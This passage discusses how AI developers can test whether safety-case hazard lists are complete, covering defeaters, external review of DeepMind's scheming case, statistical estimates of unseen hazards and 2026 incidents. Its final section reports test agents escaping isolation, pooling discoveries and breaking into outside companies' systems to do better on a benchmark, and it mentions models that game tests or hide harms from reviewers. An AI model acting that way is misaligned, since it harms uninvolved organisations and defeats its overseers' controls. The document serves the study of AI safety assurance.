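A developer can test the claim that its hazard list is complete by asking capable people to look for missing hazards, since a single major omission refutes the claim. On this view, a completeness claim becomes more credible much as a scientific theory does, by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt" and holds that it increases as people identify and eliminate reasons for doubt.

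### Kinds of defeater

DeepMind's team listed doubts about its own argument. Such doubts are called defeaters, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues distinguish three types. Suppose the hob manufacturer claims its list of hazards is complete and cites a HAZOP worksheet as evidence.

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Someone points out that the hob can produce carbon monoxide.
- An undermining defeater challenges the evidence. The team copied the worksheet from one for an older hob.
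- An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim. The worksheet is accurate, but it covers only the hob and not the ventilation of the kitchen.

Only the rebutting defeater names a missing hazard, so it is the most useful to the engineers. The other two show that the manufacturer lacks a good reason to think its list is complete, although the list may be complete.

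In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) treat a claim, and every claim that depends on it, including the top claim, as unsupported until someone investigates the defeater, or doubt, raised against it. If the defeater is right, the team has to change the system or the argument, or accept the problem as a residual risk if it is small enough. If it is wrong, the team records why, so that later readers with the same doubt can see the answer.

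Their first example of a defeater is the objection that a breakdown into cases omits some of them. Under these rules, anyone can suspend a whole safety case by writing "you may have missed a hazard" next to the list of hazards. The method therefore needs a way to decide which doubts deserve an answer.

### Whether an unthought-of hazard is a credible doubt

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method in which every step of a safety case should be deductive, meaning that the premises guarantee the conclusion. A step that addresses a list of hazards one by one therefore needs evidence that the list is complete. If the developer doesn't have this evidence yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding the side-claim "something missing here", which stays in the diagram as a reminder.

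Bloomfield and Rushby say that a finished case should be indefeasible. The team must have dealt with every doubt it knows about, and no credible doubt may remain that would change the conclusion. Known doubts can stay if the team has examined and consciously accepted them. But Bloomfield and Rushby also say that a case is not indefeasible "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". Taken literally, this rules out every safety case for a complicated system.

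Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* offers a more realistic version, in which people must be unable to imagine any new information that would change their minds. A team can meet this standard, but it is easier to meet for a team that can imagine less. For example, engineers who had never heard of carbon monoxide would meet it sooner than chemists would.

A particular hazard that nobody has thought of can't be a credible doubt, because nobody can judge whether it is credible. People can still judge the general doubt that the hazard list is probably missing a major hazard. If a company's last five lists each turned out to omit a serious hazard, dismissing this doubt about the sixth would be unreasonable. The doubt is credible for frontier AI, since OpenAI has found failures that its evaluations didn't cover and Anthropic has said that its classifier gap makes other unknown problems more likely.

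The developer then has to refute the general doubt or accept it as a residual risk. Refuting it would require showing that the list is complete, which is the original problem, and accepting it would require assessing how likely and harmful the unlisted hazards are. Barrett, Fox and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their cyber example, where the company relies on monitoring to detect new kinds of attack. If the monitoring might be too slow, someone has to assess the risk from attacks that nobody can describe. The researchers found no convincing way to do this and suggested arguing instead that the system is resilient enough to cope.

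### The defeater checklist

To help developers find doubts, Barrett, Fox and colleagues wrote a checklist with headings for faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases. These are some of the entries that bear on missing hazards:

| Entry | What a developer might do |
|---|---|
| Invalidity | Add a completeness claim wherever a step assumes that the team has identified all relevant cases |
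| Interdependencies | Consider how weaknesses in outside components could affect the system |
| Safety case interaction | Check that separate safety cases don't make incompatible assumptions |
| Availability | Include at least one threat that nobody is discussing in the literature |
| Unknown unknowns | Acknowledge the limits of the evidence and plan to monitor for unforeseen risks |

The entry on unknown unknowns is the weakest of these because any developer can satisfy it by acknowledging that some risks are unpredictable, without finding a new hazard. The monitoring plan is worth having, but it helps only after something has started to go wrong.

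The availability entry is better because a team has to find at least one threat before ticking it. The minimum of one is arbitrary, but a team that can't think of any has learned that its search goes no further than the published literature.

### Seven components at 99.3%

The earlier requirement of 99.3% confidence in each component comes from the seven-day claim in the cyber case of Barrett, Fox and colleagues. The claim's seven components are three claims based on evidence, three side-claims about whether the evidence for each is good enough, and the side-claim about delays.

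If the components are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each. For 95% overall, with the same confidence *p* in each component:

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927

The other method is to add up the doubts. The chance that at least one component is false can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of being false, so it is enough if:

7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.9929

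A safety case with fifty components would need about 99.9% confidence in each. With less optimistic numbers, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three evidence-based claims, multiplying the confidence levels gives about 20%, and adding up the doubts leaves no assurance.

If one of the seven components were the claim that the hazard list is complete, 99.3% confidence in it would mean expecting a list like this one to omit a major hazard only about once in 140 cases. No AI developer has published a track record that could support such a figure.

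The arithmetic also penalises developers for stating their assumptions, because every uncertain claim they write down lowers the total. A developer who states the completeness claim will therefore seem less confident than one who relies on it without stating it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that more thorough cases tend to score lower for this reason, and that Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to adjust the numbers upwards by hand. It would be better for reviewers to add the missing premise to every case that needs it, so that both developers are judged on the same terms.

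Many practitioners distrust such numbers. In an interview study cited by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the totals mainly to compare versions of an argument or find its weak points.

### How outsiders searched DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives an unusually full account of a search for defeaters. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft near the end.

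After some background reading, each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns before any group discussion, to prevent groupthink. The combined lists already contained many of the problems that the later work examined in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems.

The team then checked the logic of each step, drew its own model of the deployed system and developed its own pathways to severe harm, including those that seemed to need neither stealth nor situational awareness. At the end, it went back to its first lists and found several significant points it hadn't developed. One was that a model needs no stealth if the monitoring doesn't work. The team could have lost these points if it had kept only the results of its structured analysis.

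The procedure could be better at finding missing hazards. The reviewers recommend working individually before discussion, but they describe brainstorming the pathways as a group. They had also already read DeepMind's argument, so they had its threats in mind. Another team could give each reviewer only a description of the system, collect their lists of pathways, and then show them the developer's case.

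#### Counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. Bloomfield and Rushby define a counter-case as a safety case for the opposite conclusion, and suggest having a separate team write it. A counter-case is easier to complete than the original safety case because one strong defeater is enough. But a team working in complete isolation may waste effort objecting to arguments the developer never made.

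One of the three counter-cases develops the earlier doubts about DeepMind's tests. Another is against relying on human oversight, and it adds two doubts to DeepMind's own list: reviewers suffer from alert fatigue, and many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once. The third is that tests of a finished model can't justify deployment without evidence about the organisation and process that produced it.

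The three arguments show that DeepMind's reasons were not good enough, not that Gemini was dangerous, so they are closer to undercutting defeaters than to rebutting ones. None of them adds a hazard to the list, but the argument about process is still relevant to completeness, because a model's test scores don't show how hard its developer looked for other hazards.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is, as happened with the Nimrod safety case. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe, an approach the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case adopted.

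The remedy is to ask the engineer to prove that the hob is dangerous. Finding no hazards then counts as failure, so the engineer has a reason to keep looking after the obvious ones run out. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes the company's engineers recording every doubt about their own system's safety and then trying to eliminate each one. The company says this uses confirmation bias "positively", though it is describing its own method.

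Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the danger but think they can manage it within the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but say these reviewers usually take part only occasionally, and mostly near the end. In Assurance 2.0, the people writing the safety case therefore look for defeaters at every step. For each piece of evidence, they also consider how likely they would be to see it if the claim were false.

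Barrett, Fox and colleagues go further and argue that the developer's bias can be harmless. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who may argue as strongly as possible for the client because a prosecutor is arguing the other side. In their scheme, the people who wrote the case challenge it first, followed by colleagues who didn't work on it and then by outsiders. The writers revise the case after each round. As an example of what outsiders can find, the paper cites an external review that discovered a missile defence system could launch inadvertently. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset.

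The courtroom comparison works for doubts that either side could raise, because opposite biases may cancel out, but it is less apt for missing hazards. If the developer and the critic studied the same subjects and read the same papers, they may overlook the same hazard, and that shared error doesn't cancel out. Courts also give the prosecution its own investigators and the power to demand evidence, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind's case had published documents and a few answers from the company.

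Leveson's remedy has the same limit. It gives people a motive to look harder, but not knowledge they lack.

### When to stop looking

A search for missing hazards has no natural stopping point, because failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. Bloomfield and Rushby require a search thorough enough to persuade the people with a stake in the decision, but some of those people want the product released and may be easy to persuade.

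A search that finds nothing is better evidence that a hazard list is complete if the team was likely to catch an omission. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that a list lacks a major hazard, and a team then searches and finds nothing. Of 100 lists with those odds, 50 are complete and pass the search. If the team would catch an omission half the time, 25 of the incomplete lists pass too, so the chance that this list is complete is 50 in 75, or 67%. If the team would catch it nine times in ten, the chance is 91%. If the team could never have caught it, the chance is still 50%, and the search has provided no evidence, however long it took.

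Repeating the search with other teams helps a lot if their failures are independent. Suppose 50 of 100 hazard lists are complete, and each team catches half of the omissions in the rest. If eight teams search a list and find nothing missing, the chance that it is complete rises from 50% to 99.6%. But suppose that 15 of the 50 incomplete lists omit a hazard that nobody with this training would think of. Those 15 lists pass every search, so no number of similar teams can raise the chance above 50 in 65, or 77%. Near that limit, the developer would do better to ask a different kind of person, such as a grid operator or a fraud investigator, than to ask another AI safety researcher.

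Incentives can also lower the share of missing hazards that reviewers catch. Reviewers often depend on the developer's goodwill for access, and sometimes for permission to publish, as METR did with Anthropic. The reviewers of DeepMind's case worried that public criticism could discourage companies from sharing their safety cases. A reviewer who expects to need access again has a reason to leave out doubts that seem speculative, as the first report of a new hazard often will.

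Teams also have limited time to search. The DeepMind review took three months, and the safety case covered successor models for only four months, so a similar review begun on publication day would have finished shortly before the case expired. Barrett, Fox and colleagues advise teams to rank defeaters partly by effort, starting with those that need less work. This is sensible for specific doubts, but the general doubt about completeness takes more work than almost any other, so a team that runs out of time may never reach it.

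They leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence in a safety case or only restore it to its earlier level. When the claim is that the hazard list is complete, the answer depends on how the defeater arose. A reader learns almost nothing when a developer writes down fifty weak doubts and refutes them all. But if a capable critic spends a month trying to find a missing hazard and produces only weak doubts, that is some evidence that the list includes the obvious hazards. A record of refuted defeaters should therefore include who was looking, for how long and with what access.

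### Whether the decision-maker understands the argument

A thorough search is of little use if the person who approves the system doesn't understand the result. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed assessing that understanding directly. They worry that companies make decisions under growing time pressure and that AI tools can now write coherent safety documents that nobody has understood. A finished safety case used to be good evidence that its authors had thought the problem through, but that may no longer be true.

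Under their proposal, the decision-maker prepares a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case whose top claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. It covers the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. For each, the decision-maker must show they can explain it, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

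This could reveal some omissions. An executive at RobotCorp who has to predict what the coding agent would do if a reviewer were on holiday might notice that nobody has considered that situation. The method also treats a decision-maker's unease as a possible sign of a defeater, which gives people a reason to mention a worry before they can express it as a hazard. But the tests are only a design and haven't yet been tried on decision-makers. An executive could also pass all of them by fully understanding the listed hazards, even if the list is incomplete.

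### Language models as critics

Language models can search for defeaters cheaply and repeatedly, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest them as an aid to the safety case authors' own search. *CoDefeater* (2024), an early attempt, used two case studies to test whether the approach was feasible. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad et al., 2024) studied a single model at the same kind of task. Today's models are far more capable, so these studies are a poor guide to what models can now find.

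The most important measure of a model's contribution to completeness is the share of real omissions it catches. The HAZOP study described earlier instead measured the share of a model's suggestions that made sense. When that share is low, reviewers waste time, but a model that raises ninety useless doubts and one hazard that everyone had missed still improves the hazard list, provided that someone reads all ninety-one suggestions.

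Barrett, Fox and colleagues used language models differently, to estimate how likely known defeaters were to be right. Their panel had 50 "experts", all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing roles such as economist or futurist. Each gave a probability, then saw a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the predicted events happened. This is a limited achievement, because someone who knew only that 40% of the events would happen could be perfectly calibrated by answering 40% every time.

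The panel then assessed eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right, and the eighth, that models scheme and get around the fine-tuning used to test them, a 19% chance. Ten repeated runs produced similar answers, which the team saw as a strength. But fifty copies of one model have the same training, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between fifty people with different backgrounds. The panel also assessed only doubts that people had already written down.

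If a developer uses a misaligned language model as a critic and asks it to list the ways it could cause harm, the model may leave out the one it intends to use. Asking another company's model makes this less likely, although the two models may have learned about AI risk from much the same books and websites.

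## Estimating the hazards nobody has found

A search that finds no missing hazards is strong evidence of completeness only if the searchers were likely to notice an omission, and people usually have to guess how likely that was. Sometimes they can estimate it from the hazards already found, using how much two lists overlap or how many hazards have turned up only once. Statisticians developed these methods to count animals and species, and software engineers later borrowed them to count defects.

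### Capture-recapture

A biologist who wants to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. If most of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake. The same reasoning applies when two teams independently list the hazards of one system.

Suppose team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. Team A has found 12 of team B's 15, or 80%. If it has also found 80% of all the hazards, the total is:

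*20 × 15 / 12 = 25*

The teams have 23 different hazards between them, so the estimate is that two are missing.

This works only if team B's list is a fair sample of all the hazards. Suppose there are ten more that neither team could have found, because nobody on either team knows how an electricity grid works. The two lists and the estimate of 25 stay the same, but the true total is 35, so the teams have missed 12 hazards instead of two.

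The estimate can be badly wrong even if every hazard can be found. A system might have 20 easy hazards, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 20 hazards, and the two lists share about 16. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which implies that the teams have found nearly all the hazards, when about 16 are still missing.

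The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in misuse and the other in accidents, they might share only three hazards, and the formula would give a total of 100. Asking different kinds of people is a good way to find more hazards, but it makes the overlap between their lists harder to interpret.

Someone also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. The teams that analysed the ammonia store sometimes used one name for different events. If four of the 12 shared entries each covered two different hazards, the overlap would be eight and the estimate would rise to about 38, of which the teams would have found 27.

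### Accuracy on software defects

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested capture-recapture on software requirements documents that contained 15 to 29 known defects. The data came from experiments at NASA in which six to eight professionals separately read each document. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six inspectors from these readers and compared the estimates from six formulas with the known number of defects.

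The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the formulas met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20% and no wild overestimates. They recommended the jackknife, a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. With three inspectors, its typical estimate was still 27% too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions.

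Even these tests may overstate the method's accuracy. In the documents from NASA's own projects, the "known" defects were those people had detected later in development, so leaving out a defect that nobody ever found would not have counted as an error in the estimate.

A rough estimate can still lead to a good decision. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a company that wants its inspectors to find at least 57% of the defects in a document. Suppose they have found 20 out of 30, and a capture-recapture formula estimates the total at 24. The estimate is 20% too low, but the company correctly decides not to inspect the document again, because 20 is more than 57% of either number. In simulations with two inspectors, one version of the formula led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a document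 twice.

Safety cases have less room for error because they are meant to show that no major hazard is missing. A team could find 57% of the major hazards and still miss several that could kill people. The simulated inspectors also each had some chance of finding each defect, so the simulations didn't cover cases where two people are unable to find the same defect.

Another way to measure how much a team misses is to plant defects and count how many it finds. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software to a 1972 proposal by Mills. An AI developer could plant ten faults in a description of its own safeguards, such as a monitor that doesn't cover one platform. If analysts found eight of them along with 16 real hazards, the developer might infer that they had also found 80% of the real hazards, and that there were 20 in total. But critics of Mills's method argued that planted defects are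 much easier to find than natural ones, in which case there would be more than 20 real hazards.

No frontier AI developer appears to have published either kind of estimate for its hazard list. Even for software, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that researchers had mostly evaluated capture-recapture and that experience of applying it was needed.

### The Good-Turing estimate

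A developer might want to know whether red-teaming has stopped finding new types of problem. Suppose testers have filed 200 reports, each describing one problem, and 30 of them describe a type of problem that appears in no other report. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next report shows a new type at about 30/200, or 15%.

Even if it had arrived last, a report would have described a new type of problem as long as no other report described the same type. This is true of 30 of the 200 reports.

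The estimate doesn't give the number of unseen types, since the 15% could be spread over a few dozen uncommon types or thousands of rare ones. A related formula, Chao's estimator, also uses the number of types seen exactly twice. If there were 15 of these, the formula would give an estimate of at least 30² / (2 × 15) = 30 unseen types.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to decide when a developer has tested an AI agent enough. Its method accounts for the possibility that a developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops at the first good result has just been lucky.

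The method works by imagining a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each test that it won't reveal a new type of failure. Suppose the gambler's money grows by 5% when there is no new type and shrinks by 45% when there is. This is a fair bet if the chance of a new type is 10%, and a losing one if the chance is higher. As long as the chance stays at 10% or above, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 probability of ever reaching $20. So if the money reaches $20, the developer can stop with 95% confidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. At these odds, reaching $20 would take 62 tests in a row without a new type of failure. The full method combines many such gamblers, who bet different amounts and start at different times.

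Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 sessions in which real people used coding agents. A language model identified the failures, which the researchers then grouped into 538 types. The chance that the next randomly drawn session would show a new type of failure started at around 15% and fell slowly as they drew more sessions. In one set of experiments, they needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10%.

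Even after that much testing, if a company released the agent and people used it for a million sessions, up to about 100,000 of them could show a type of failure that nobody had seen in testing. Most of these failures might be trivial, but the estimate doesn't measure their severity.

Developers may also need more than one example of a problem before they can deal with it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the Good-Turing estimate from situations that a machine-learning system has never encountered to include those it has encountered too few times to handle reliably.

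### Severity, new models and new types

The 15% would be the same whether the 30 one-off reports described rude replies or deleted databases. It also depends mainly on problems that happen fairly often. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions adds only one in a million to the chance of seeing something new, even if it would kill a thousand people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

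RobotCorp wants the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000. To be 95% sure of this from trials alone, it would need about 30,000 independent three-month trials without any such harm.

The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that the next report comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A more capable model violates this assumption because it can do things the old model couldn't. If the tested model wasn't skilled enough to break into a bank, none of the 200 reports would describe a break-in, and the 15% would not reflect the chance that its successor attempts one.

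Similar problems can arise without a new model. Red-teamers deliberately look for hazards, so the 15% applies to the next red-team report rather than the next customer. Li and colleagues' method can correct for testing on the wrong mix of tasks, but only if the developer knows how that mix differs from real use. And if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the tests are a poor sample of its behaviour even when the tasks are realistic.

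The result also depends on what counts as a new type. If every failure is its own type, all 200 reports are one-offs and the estimate is 100%, but if they all count as "harmful output", the estimate is zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the Good-Turing estimate to measure how much of what models can produce is still unsampled, and notes that counting paraphrases as different items makes the estimate too high. Li and colleagues suggest, among other options, calling a failure new if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't have prevented it. The estimate would then be the chance that the next reported failure gets past current safeguards, which is closer to what a safety case needs.

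*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that within one field of use, the number of types of AI failure found grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Going from 1,000 failures to 10,000 would then add only as many types as going from 100 to 1,000. But the paper acknowledges that this growth curve has not been measured, because existing catalogues give only a final count.

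### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a developer calculates that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the developer's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

*P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)*

Here P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening if it is, then:

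*P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001*

The case therefore supports a risk estimate of about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the developer's figure. More tests on the listed hazards would hardly lower this estimate. Even if they reduced the calculated risk from those hazards to one in a billion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand.

If a safety case relies on a list of hazards, its argument is unsound when the list omits a major one. P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound, is therefore at least as large as the chance of such an omission. Anthropic can also use the second half of the formula to split its estimate of uncovered harm into factors.

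Barrett and colleagues likewise separate a claim about risk from confidence in that claim, using the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is wrong one time in twenty. But someone planning an outdoor wedding also needs to know whether to expect drizzle or a hurricane when the forecast is wrong, and P(X|not A) adds this information.

The failure rate of similar arguments gives a rough estimate of P(not A), the probability that an argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, since a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. AI safety cases may fail more often, because the field is newer and the developer often wants a particular answer.

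A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the risk it calculated. The collider had run for five years when two researchers noticed a gap. The argument had relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Correcting the argument gave an even lower risk, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

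### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science have a closely related problem. To work out how probable a theory is, they need to compare it with every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. They group the unknown alternatives under a "catch-all hypothesis", the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. But nobody can say what evidence to expect if the catch-all is true, because its contents are unknown.

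The same difficulty affects evidence that an AI system is safe. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has a major unlisted hazard, and the system then runs for three months without incident. If such a hazard had a 90% chance of causing an incident in that time, the reviewer's estimate should fall from 30% to about 4%. If it had only a 1% chance, the estimate should stay at almost 30%. The reviewer has to estimate how likely the hazard was to cause an incident without knowing what the hazard is.

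The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the historical record is a reason to take the catch-all seriously. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported as well as the ones they held, and that later scientists accepted. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and infers that today's scientists are probably missing such theories too.

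Ord and colleagues give an example that fits this pattern, although they don't present it as one of Stanford's. Lord Kelvin calculated from how fast the Earth had cooled that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, and a checklist of known heat sources could not have included it.

Hazard lists often omit hazards that existing knowledge could have revealed. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Anthropic's contractor platforms were a similar omission, since people at the company knew that they existed. A better search can find hazards like these, whereas correcting Kelvin's mistake required a discovery in physics.

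Critics of Stanford can reply that science now has far more people and better methods, so old failures are a poor guide to present ones. A developer could make the same argument about its hazard lists, but it should then be able to show that recent lists have missed fewer major hazards than earlier ones.

### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

Someone could fairly ask where the two figures of 1% came from. Here is the risk that a case claiming one in a million would support under other assumptions:

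| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The objection has merit because the answers differ by a factor of 5,000. Anyone who quotes a single figure from this table as the risk of an AI system is claiming more than the table supports.

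But a developer can't avoid the problem by leaving the numbers out. If it approves a system because the risk is one in a million, it is treating the chance of harm through a flawed argument as practically zero, which is also a guess, and a very optimistic one. In an extreme example, the 2017 paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing a possible black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is surely much larger than that.

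*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection by comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to decide, and rough expert judgements may be all they have.

The formula can also be used in reverse to work out what a developer would need to believe. Suppose RobotCorp's reviewers think there is a 30% chance that its list omits a major hazard. To keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000, the chance that an omitted hazard causes unacceptable harm within three months would have to be below about 1 in 3,000. RobotCorp would then have to explain why that chance is so low, and reviewers could assess the explanation without agreeing on an exact probability.

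Ord and colleagues used this approach on the Large Hadron Collider. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality had a serious flaw. Even then, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had given a good reason to believe it was.

They also consider the worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. A developer can't use this reply if its system has a plausible way to cause a catastrophe.

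A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. The collider's safety report first argued that any black holes would evaporate. It then argued that if they didn't evaporate, they would also keep their electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already have become apparent because cosmic rays would have produced them in nature. Finally, it argued that even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Two AI safety arguments that rely on the same hazard list don't have this advantage, because a hazard missing from the list could defeat both.

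## The incidents of 2026 and safety that depends less on the list

In 2026, AI agents that their developers were testing broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations. Anyone can now compare these events with the hazard lists that developers published beforehand. The incidents also led OpenAI to rely more on safeguards that could work even against hazards nobody has listed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

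Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

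The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and searched other companies' systems for material about the test.

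Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of machines. They also copied some private data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

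Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Most of them already had the string of characters that counted as an answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

### Listed or unlisted

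OpenAI's April 2025 framework, published fifteen months earlier, tracked cybersecurity and included "Undermining Safeguards" as a research category. The technical report adds a more detailed list of the risks that the test environment's controls were meant to prevent.

Whether the July attack was on these lists depends on how one describes it:

| Description of the hazard | Listed before the attack? |
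|---|---|
| A model has dangerous cyber capabilities | Yes, as a tracked category |
| A model undermines safeguards | Yes, as a research category |
| A test run makes uncontrolled connections to the internet | Yes, with controls that failed |
| Agents in separate runs pool their discoveries | Apparently not |
| Agents attack an uninvolved company to do better on a test | Apparently not |

A developer defending its list will choose a description from the top of this table, and a critic will choose one from the bottom. It is fairer to use the level of detail that engineers need to design the safeguards. A barrier between each run and the internet addresses uncontrolled connections, but engineers worried about agents pooling their discoveries also have to consider what happens when one agent in a thousand gets through and tells the rest. OpenAI's barriers addressed uncontrolled connections but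 apparently not pooled discoveries, so the list was incomplete at this level of detail.

One could also argue that the hazard was listed but thought unlikely. OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" (impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents), but these factors had little to do with chance. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent and to collaborate. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that couldn't solve a task but wouldn't give up were more likely to look for help. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of the three factors as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the probability of the attack.

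OpenAI can also point out in its defence that its framework covers only severe harm. The attack did limited lasting damage, so the losses don't prove that a pathway to catastrophe was missing from the list. But hundreds of unsupervised agents using other people's credentials are still clearly a hazard. If they had believed that a hospital's computers held the answers, the same behaviour might have done far more harm.

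### The other incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The tests were supposed to be isolated, so this looks like a listed hazard whose safeguard failed.

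The pathway is harder to find on any list when it is described in more detail. Even the eight pathways Anthropic published two weeks after this disclosure don't include a model breaking into a bystander's systems during a test. Anthropic may well have considered this hazard and excluded it, because three break-ins are far from a catastrophe.

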